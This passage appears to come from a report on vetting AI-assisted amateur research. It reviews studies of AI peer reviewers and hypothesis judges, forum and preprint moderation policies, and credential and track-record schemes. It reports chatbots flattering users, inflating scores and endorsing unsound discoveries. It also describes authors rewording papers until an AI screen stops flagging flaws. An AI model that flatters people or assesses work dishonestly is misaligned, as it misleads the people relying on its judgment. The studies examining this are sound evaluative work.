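*Auditing AI peer reviewers* also had each system review unaltered copies of the papers and counted how many complaints were clearly false, because a reviewer who objected to every sentence would find every planted error. Leaving out the two small models, the rate of clearly false complaints was below 9% for every system in astrophysics, and below 10% for six of the nine others tested in machine learning.

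Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these complaints were clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. An amateur who asks a chatbot to check equations may therefore spend a lot of time trying to fix ones that are already correct. These rates are approximate because AI models and software judged the complaints, and the software that judged those about mathematics was part of Skepthical, one of the systems being compared.

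A good paper can still draw justified complaints. Skepthical made 205 complaints about the 30 unaltered papers, about seven per paper, and only about seven of the 205 were clearly false. Ordinary papers evidently contain many small faults, so a forum that rejected every submission with a valid complaint would reject almost all of them.

The number of complaints is more informative. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, which used citations, awards and human review scores to classify papers as weak or strong, GPT-5.5 made an average of 22 comments on weak papers and 16 on strong ones. When a weak paper was paired with a strong one, the weak paper had more comments 83% of the time. Comment counts could help an expert decide what to read first, but these papers came from opposite ends of the quality range, and most real pairs would be harder to tell apart.

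### Higher scores for the same research

In July 2026, Science News covered the weaknesses of AI reviewers in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026). The article draws in part on *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), in which language models rewrote 60 conference papers without running any new experiments, and AI reviewers scored both versions. The rewriting raised scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale and cost about 25 cents a paper.

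The rewritten papers contained more cautious words such as "may" and more emphatic ones such as "robust". Some also contained new interpretations that the experiments did not support. *Review Arcade* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which superficial automated edits raised the overall score of 36% of papers.

Some of this increase may be deserved, since clearer writing can merit a better score. But the unsupported interpretations should have lowered the scores, and even a small increase could push a borderline paper past a fixed threshold. *Review Arcade* suggests having human reviewers assess the original and edited versions, which would help show whether the increase is deserved.

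The AI reviewers also scored the papers higher than humans did, with averages of 7.3 for GPT-based reviewers and 6.1 for Claude-based ones, compared with 4.3 for humans. The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with the human scores. Agreement between two chatbots may therefore reflect a shared preference for a certain kind of writing. The AI reviewers reused questions too. The phrase "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers.

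### Asking a model whether an idea is sound

Amateurs often consult a chatbot before there is a paper to review. To find out how well models judge ideas, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses. Language models had generated these hypotheses from the puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The 6,749 who took part rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each hypothesis was, and whether they would pursue it. Removing careless responses left 25,139 sets of ratings.

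Three AI judges then rated hypotheses on the same nine-point scale. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The scientists were harsh on weak ideas, while the AI judges rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Telling the judges to use extreme scores barely widened the spread of their ratings.

The judges also favoured ideas written by AI. DeepSeek R1 gave them an average of 7.3 for novelty, compared with 6.2 for the hypotheses in the authors' papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave averages of 6.7 and 4.4, respectively. An amateur who develops an idea with one chatbot and asks another to judge it will therefore probably get some undeserved praise.

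Approval from a judge that approves nearly everything is weak evidence that an idea is sound. For example, if 10% of ideas were sound, and a model approved 90% of the sound ones and 80% of the unsound ones, an idea it approved would have only about an 11% chance of being sound.

When the models proposed hypotheses themselves, they also rarely suggested that an expected effect was absent. Scientists did so in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. A chatbot is therefore unlikely to suggest that the effect an amateur hopes to explain may not exist.

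Bao and colleagues used expert ratings to train a small model, known as a reward model, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. On new pairs in biology, it picked the higher-rated hypothesis 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for the chance of being true. The best existing reward models were right about half the time, roughly the same as guessing.

A model that is right about two-thirds of the time can help sort a long list of ideas, but an amateur can't use it to find out whether a particular idea is sound. It only compares two ideas, and both may be bad. It also predicts scientists' opinions of the hypotheses, and nobody tested the hypotheses to check those opinions. The scientists knew that the ideas came from AI, which may have made some of them stricter.

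Models are more useful when the question has a specific, checkable answer. GPT-5.5 can find most of the planted errors in a paper, and a person can check each passage it flags. So an amateur will usually learn more by asking a model for the weakest step in an argument, or for an observation that would disprove the idea, than by asking for a verdict.

### Requiring evidence for every claim

Reviewers can check a paper more easily if its author has recorded which file supports each claim. In *ResearchLoop*, Xia and Wang (2026) tested a system that makes an AI agent keep such a record. Before a claim can go into the paper, the agent has to link it to a research question and supply the kinds of evidence the claim requires.

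A test of ResearchLoop used 16 artificial research tasks, such as comparing benchmark results and explaining conflicting experiments, and ran each task three times with a single model. A script counted the claims that had no recorded evidence. About 13% of claims had none with ordinary prompting, compared with about 5% with ResearchLoop. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08), so it may be due to chance.

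The measure also favours ResearchLoop, because the script checks for the same trail of evidence that the system requires the agent to leave. In one of Xia and Wang's examples, the system checks only that the required files exist. A file of irrelevant numbers would pass, so a person would still have to check the contents.

A smaller experiment avoids this problem by using the official tests of a scientific coding benchmark. The same coding agent passed 7 of 50 steps with ordinary prompting and 24 with ResearchLoop. The difference is large, but it comes from one run of each version on public problems. Still, keeping the record takes an amateur little effort, and it lets a reviewer who doubts a number know which file to open.

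### AI first, experts second

Many people would like AI to screen submissions so that experts read only what remains. The main argument for this is cost. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of $365 to reproduce a study at ten leading economics journals, while a basic AI review costs less than a dollar. They argue that even an unreliable automated check can be worthwhile where nobody would otherwise check. AI reviewers also find different things from human reviewers. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

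Baumann and colleagues oppose letting current AI write reviews but accept using it for tasks whose results people can quickly verify, such as finding invented references. A screen could do such tasks well. Whether it can do more depends on what happens after it finds an error.

Suppose a paper has three serious errors, and an AI reviewer has an independent 70% chance of finding each one. It will find at least one of them 97% of the time, so it reliably shows that the paper needs more work. But it will find all three only 34% of the time. If authors fix every error it finds and resubmit, about two-thirds of such papers will still contain a serious error.

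Running the same reviewer again won't necessarily find the remaining errors. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper, and the repeats found no additional errors. A different model has a better chance of finding them, but none of his systems found the seven deletions.

The screen becomes much weaker if authors use the same model to prepare their papers. In the forum with 20 right and 980 wrong submissions, if the AI reviewer stops 70% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, experts have 314 papers to read instead of 1,000. But authors can run the same model on their drafts and reword each passage until the model no longer flags it. If the screen then stops only 10% of the wrong submissions, experts have 902 papers to read, and the remaining flaws are ones the model misses.

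Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish the models and prompts they use for reviewing, so that outsiders can test them. Their reasons are good, but publication also makes it easier for authors to tailor papers to the reviewer. A forum could reduce this conflict by using several models from different companies and publishing the details of each round after it ends, although the models would still share some blind spots.

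The measured detection rates are high enough for a forum to send submissions back with specific objections and ask the authors to answer them with evidence. They don't justify accepting a paper because the AI raises no more objections, or rejecting one because of its score. An expert should also read a random sample of the papers the screen stops. Otherwise the forum can't estimate how many correct results it is losing.

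The experts who read the remaining papers should probably list their own objections before they open the AI's report. Brodeur and colleagues did not test this order, but they found that AI-assisted teams were less likely than teams without AI to find major errors.

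## What forums, preprint servers and software projects observed

An amateur can ask a chatbot to review a result before sending it to anyone, but the usefulness of the review depends on how the amateur asks. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025), by eggsyntax, a member of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, explains how to ask. The post is for people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help.

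According to the post, one warning sign is that the person has not published peer-reviewed research in that area. Another is that a chatbot has told them the discovery is important, after a long conversation or with its memory switched on. The theory often combines several fields and uses words such as "recursive", "fractal" and "quantum". The chatbot may also have said that the person's doubts show the theory is right.

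eggsyntax recommends three steps:

1. Give a written summary to a leading model that has never seen the project, with memory off, and ask for a critical analysis.
2. Turn the idea into a prediction that could fail, register the prediction and the planned analysis publicly, and then run the experiment.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, and share it with the raw data and the results of the first two steps.

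The first step is to start a fresh session, because the earlier conversation contains signs of what the person hopes to hear. The suggested prompt doesn't mention whose work it is, because models tend to reassure an author. People should decide how much weight to give the answer before they see it, since an unwelcome one is easy to dismiss afterwards. They also shouldn't show the criticism to the original chatbot, which would probably explain it away. But even in a fresh session, the model still has its usual blind spots.

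An experiment avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on any chatbot's assessment of the theory. But designing one that could refute the theory takes skill, and eggsyntax admits that the post covers in a paragraph what people spend years learning. The second step also doesn't apply to pure mathematics. The third step helps mainly by moving work from the reader to the author.

Some readers tested how well models judge such work. One tried the prompt on their own draft, which argued that ageing extends lifespan and which they considered rather crank-like. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1's assessment was closest to the writer's own. Another reader had GPT-5 Pro repeatedly rework a long AI-written text, which the reader never read. The model then ranked it above two well-known essays. These models are now old, but anyone who consults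 several models can still choose to believe the most favourable assessment.

Charlie Steiner objected that a lot of good science has no hypothesis or experiment of its own. People make observations, build equipment or find simpler explanations for existing data. He would ask whether the author knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax largely agreed but kept the stricter wording, because people who have fooled themselves would assume that any exception applied to them.

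Other commenters pointed out that a result can be correct and new without interesting anyone. One suggested asking a model to search for earlier work on an idea instead of asking whether the idea is new, because models too readily answer yes to that question.

### A reader who kept going

Someone who read the warning in 2025 later described its effect in a comment. The reader was deep in a theoretical project with AI support, noticed an "eerie overlap" with the list of signs, and at first felt humiliated. But the project was in the style of cybernetics, an older field that relied on observation and reasoning more than experiments, and the AI had only helped to organise the argument. The reader half-decided that the post was about other people and carried on.

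The reader wrote to experts, who never replied. The reader didn't want to post the ideas publicly in case they were good. Eventually the reader decided to write them up for peer review, because a referee would have to make an honest attempt to judge them.

This is one person's account, and it doesn't show whether the theory was any good. But eggsyntax's warning signs mostly describe how a project came about, and people can usually find some way their own project differs. A failed prediction would have been harder to explain away. The experts didn't respond, so the reader got no verdict. Peer review would have settled the matter, but it would have taken up a referee's time.

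### How much arrives

LessWrong's moderators check newcomers' posts before they appear. In mid-2025, Raemon estimated in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were reporting that they had discovered an emergent, recursive process while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table gave an average of about 8 a day for the previous month, up from less than one. Raemon also thought that, of the roughly 30 new users in each morning's queue, the team turned away more than three-quarters for submitting AI slop (careless machine-written text). Since the first estimate was too high, the second may be as well.

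LessWrong may get more than its share of AI-assisted amateur research because chatbots recommend it. One reader spent 20 minutes asking chatbots where to post such a discovery, and they all suggested LessWrong.

Eight months later, Raemon was seeing fewer of these posts and more reports of machine-learning experiments. The posters often said they had trained in another field and had tried in good faith to check the work. The experiments sounded plausible but usually came without an explanation of why they should be interesting, and the moderators disagreed about a couple of them. Moderators had been able to reject the obvious nonsense in seconds, so a smaller number of better submissions could easily take more time overall.

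Preprint servers have had a similar influx. engrXiv's *Wrap of 2025* (2025) describes engineering papers coherent enough to pass a quick look, and reports that moderators declined roughly half of submissions. arXiv, which has nearly 30 staff, now receives an average of about 24,000 papers a month. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that the number of papers held back for closer review had risen even faster than the rejection rate. None of these figures separates amateurs from professionals.

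A LessWrong moderator said that the team spends 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting about a dozen obviously AI-written posts. That is about 25 to 75 seconds per post, which is enough time to look at who wrote it and how it reads, but not to check whether it is right. Full reviews at two hours each would take about 24 hours a day.

### Rules about the text

Good presentation used to be a rough sign that an author knew the field. Singh (2025), who visited arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, for an article about AI slop on the server, argues that it no longer is. Some forums now treat text that sounds like a chatbot as a warning sign and reject it.

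LessWrong's *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from including any AI-written text. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) lets established members include it in labelled blocks. The same rules cover human writing that AI has substantially edited, but not code, light edits, or facts and arguments found with AI help. The site automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI-text detector.

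The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. If a reader asks why the author is so confident about a sentence the author didn't write, the author may realize that they aren't confident about it. This matters for quality control because a person who can defend every claim in a paper has probably checked it.

But the rule doesn't directly stop any of the six kinds of flaw. A chatbot's faulty proof will pass if someone rewrites it in their own words. The rule also excludes correct proofs that are in a chatbot's words. Liam Price's proof of an Erdős conjecture would have failed as a first post, although experts found a valuable idea in it.

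Detectors can also misclassify human writing. One writer complained that LessWrong had rejected their post as AI-written although they had not used AI. Neel Nanda, who has written several popular posts, dictates rough drafts and has Gemini turn them into text in his style. He worried that the new rule covered these posts. The moderators found that they scored zero on the detector and told him that light editing of dictation was fine. A newcomer is unlikely to get such a careful answer. The moderators don't trust authors to judge whether AI-edited text still says what they mean, because even well-regarded members often get this wrong.

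A critic of the rule argued that it makes people both produce good research with AI and persuade readers to look inside a labelled block. A moderator replied that an expert could verify such a result and write it up with little extra effort. Most amateurs don't know an expert, but the moderator may be right about those who do.

The Effective Altruism Forum first asked authors to disclose AI writing. Some disclosed uses that didn't matter, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it heavily. Since July 2026 the forum has automatically labelled posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, and let readers decide whether to read them. A ban would exclude more sound work, but some readers will still skip any post with a label.

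Cohen reports that SocArXiv stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, to relieve its moderators and give itself time to write a policy. This crude filter kept out good papers on AI along with bad ones and did not stop flawed papers on other subjects. SocArXiv still accepted 355 new papers in the 30 days to mid-February, 37% above its 2025 pace.

LessWrong publishes what it rejects, and the others could do the same. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that this is partly because moderators are fallible and outsiders should be able to catch their mistakes. An expert could read a random sample of that page and estimate how much sound work LessWrong rejects under its rules.

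### Rules about the author

Until January 2026, a first-time author could post on arXiv with just an email address from a recognised institution. Jones (2026) reports that newcomers now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, says the change is meant to curb fraudulent submissions. In mathematics, however, authors may get automatic endorsement if they have an institutional email address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted, according to *Math Endorsement*.

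An arXiv endorser must have posted enough papers in the field between three months and five years ago. arXiv asks endorsers to know the author or look at the paper, and to refuse anyone unfamiliar with the basic facts of the subject. Endorsers don't have to read the paper in detail or check that it is correct. Endorsement therefore stops people who plainly don't know the field, but it won't reliably catch a subtle error, an invented dataset or a previously published result.

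arXiv's endorsement requirement excludes capable people who don't know anyone who could endorse them. arXiv suggests that they write to authors whose work they cite, but tells them not to email large numbers of people. The LessWrong reader whose letters went unanswered would probably have had no more success this way. In January 2026 an independent researcher asked arXiv for a provisional route with an internal review, and later disclosed a disability and requested accommodation. By the researcher's account, arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions.

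Checking an author's standing is also weak protection against insiders. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that members of large collaborations had posted papers without their colleagues' approval, and that outsiders had added a collaboration's name to their own papers.

### Rules about the claim

Some rules test part of what a paper claims. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began to require proof of peer review for review articles and position papers. arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of existing rules, according to 404 Media, and said AI had made papers without new results fast and easy to write. The requirement screens out flaws that referees catch, but it also delays or excludes good surveys that no journal has accepted. It doesn't apply to papers that claim a new result, so it doesn't check most amateur discoveries.

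Invented references are much easier to check, since anyone can look them up. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, announced a one-year ban for authors who left clear signs of unchecked AI output. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue would have to accept each new paper before they could submit it, he told Times Higher Education (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*). The terms sounded milder by July, when Sigurðsson said that suspended authors could ask for reinstatement and that only some would need peer-reviewed work first, typically three papers.

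arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence" before it suspends anyone, so the rule should rarely punish a careful author. It probably misses most careless ones, because a program can remove every false reference from a paper whose main argument is still wrong. A false reference is still informative about the rest of the paper, since someone who didn't check the references may not have checked the proof either. Sigurðsson expects any detection tool to have a short useful life as models improve and authors react.

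Software projects can test a contribution by running it. The *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* of web-platform-tests, a shared collection of tests for web browsers, allows AI-assisted code but requires contributors to label AI-written text in discussions and keep it out of the main message. The project may ban people who repeatedly ignore the rules. The stricter rules for discussions seem sensible, because people have to read them without the automated tests that help check code.

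The curl project, which makes a free program for transferring data, used to pay people who found security holes in it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's reports were AI slop and about 5% described real vulnerabilities, a far smaller share than in earlier years. Three or four people spent half an hour or more on each report. At that rate, checking 20 reports took at least 30 hours of work and turned up about one real vulnerability.

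Stenberg's figures also show that a ban on AI text could have achieved little. Three-quarters of the reports were neither slop nor real vulnerabilities, so even removing all the slop would have raised the share of valid reports only from 5% to about 6%.

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, to remove the incentive to send unchecked ones. That probably also discourages some skilled people who hunt for bugs for money. Stenberg doesn't object to AI itself. In the autumn of 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible bugs that he had found with AI tools, and it led to dozens of fixes.

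### Capable outsiders and scarce reviewers

The strongest objection to checking credentials is that it excludes people who have produced some of the best results. Price had no advanced training, and the person who completed the Busy Beaver proof is known only as mxdys. An author's credentials have no bearing on whether a paper is true, and fully credentialed professionals withdraw papers too.

Moderators reply that they can't give every paper the attention it would need. arXiv describes endorsement as a way to keep its content relevant at much lower cost than peer review, and points out that people without an endorsement can still use their own websites or submit to journals. In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, Gwern suggests requiring authors to improve any AI-written text before posting it, unless it is posted as a sample of model output.

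Suppose the forum from earlier, with 20 right and 980 wrong submissions, required endorsement, and that endorsement admitted 60% of the authors with right results and 5% of the others. The forum would then have 12 right submissions and 49 wrong ones to review. A reviewer who passes 95% of right results and 10% of wrong ones would accept about 11 right and 5 wrong, so about 70% of the accepted results would be right. Without endorsement, two independent reviewers reached only 65%, and they needed 1,117 reviews instead of 61. But endorsement would also exclude eight of the 20 right results before anyone read them.

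The 60% and 5% are invented, and nobody has measured the real figures. If endorsement instead admitted only 20% of the 20 outsiders with correct results, it would exclude 16 of them. Outsiders' correct results may also be the ones a field is least likely to produce on its own.

Both sides have a good case when checking a claim takes an expert hours, but the case for credentials is much weaker when a computer can check the claim. A server could waive endorsement for a formal proof of a statement that an expert has already reviewed, or for a counterexample that a short program can confirm. Most papers in medicine or economics wouldn't qualify and would still need someone to read them.

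### What a track record would need

Volunteer projects mostly avoid the argument over whom to admit by admitting everyone. Space Warps gives a newcomer's votes no weight until it has used planted images to test how well that person recognises gravitational lenses. Volunteers don't need to know an astronomer to join, and one who classifies images poorly does little harm.

Forum voting systems give users a kind of track record. A LessWrong moderator once proposed limiting new users by default to one post a week and one comment a day. Another member suggested a credit balance for trustworthy AI use, which people would overdraw by repeatedly posting slop. But upvotes measure what readers like, and a record used to decide whose research to read first would have to measure how often each person's claims turn out to be right.

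Scoring amateur researchers on their past accuracy would take a long time. Space Warps can score a volunteer within a few sessions, but an amateur may finish only a few papers a year, and others may not find the flaws in them for years. Even if experts have confirmed someone's first five results, that person's true error rate could still be as high as 45%, because a person who is wrong that often would get five right in a row about 5% of the time.

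Amateurs could build a track record faster on smaller tasks with known answers, such as finding planted errors in AI-written papers or reproducing a published experiment. These tasks measure whether a person can notice when a model is wrong, the skill an amateur working with AI most needs. Organisers would have to plant errors as hard to spot as real ones and keep the answers away from the models.

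The record should include every claim a person submits, even those withdrawn or refuted. Otherwise it will only show that the person tried often enough to succeed. Authors could also state in advance how likely they think each result is to hold up. If someone gives ten results a 90% chance each and only four hold up, readers will know to discount that person's next 90% estimate.

An amateur's record also depends on which model they used and how they checked its work. Someone who did well with one model may do worse with another, or in a field where they can't follow the argument, so the record needs to include the model, the field and the method of checking. Planted tasks would let people update the record when one of these changes, without waiting years for new papers.

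New accounts would start with no credit, so that nobody could escape a bad record by registering again. To keep the record from becoming another credential that shuts newcomers out, a forum could set aside some reviewing time each month for randomly chosen newcomers. This would also let it estimate how much good work newcomers submit. A good record should get a claim read by an expert sooner, but the claim would still need checking, because even a person with an excellent record can be wrong about an old conjecture.
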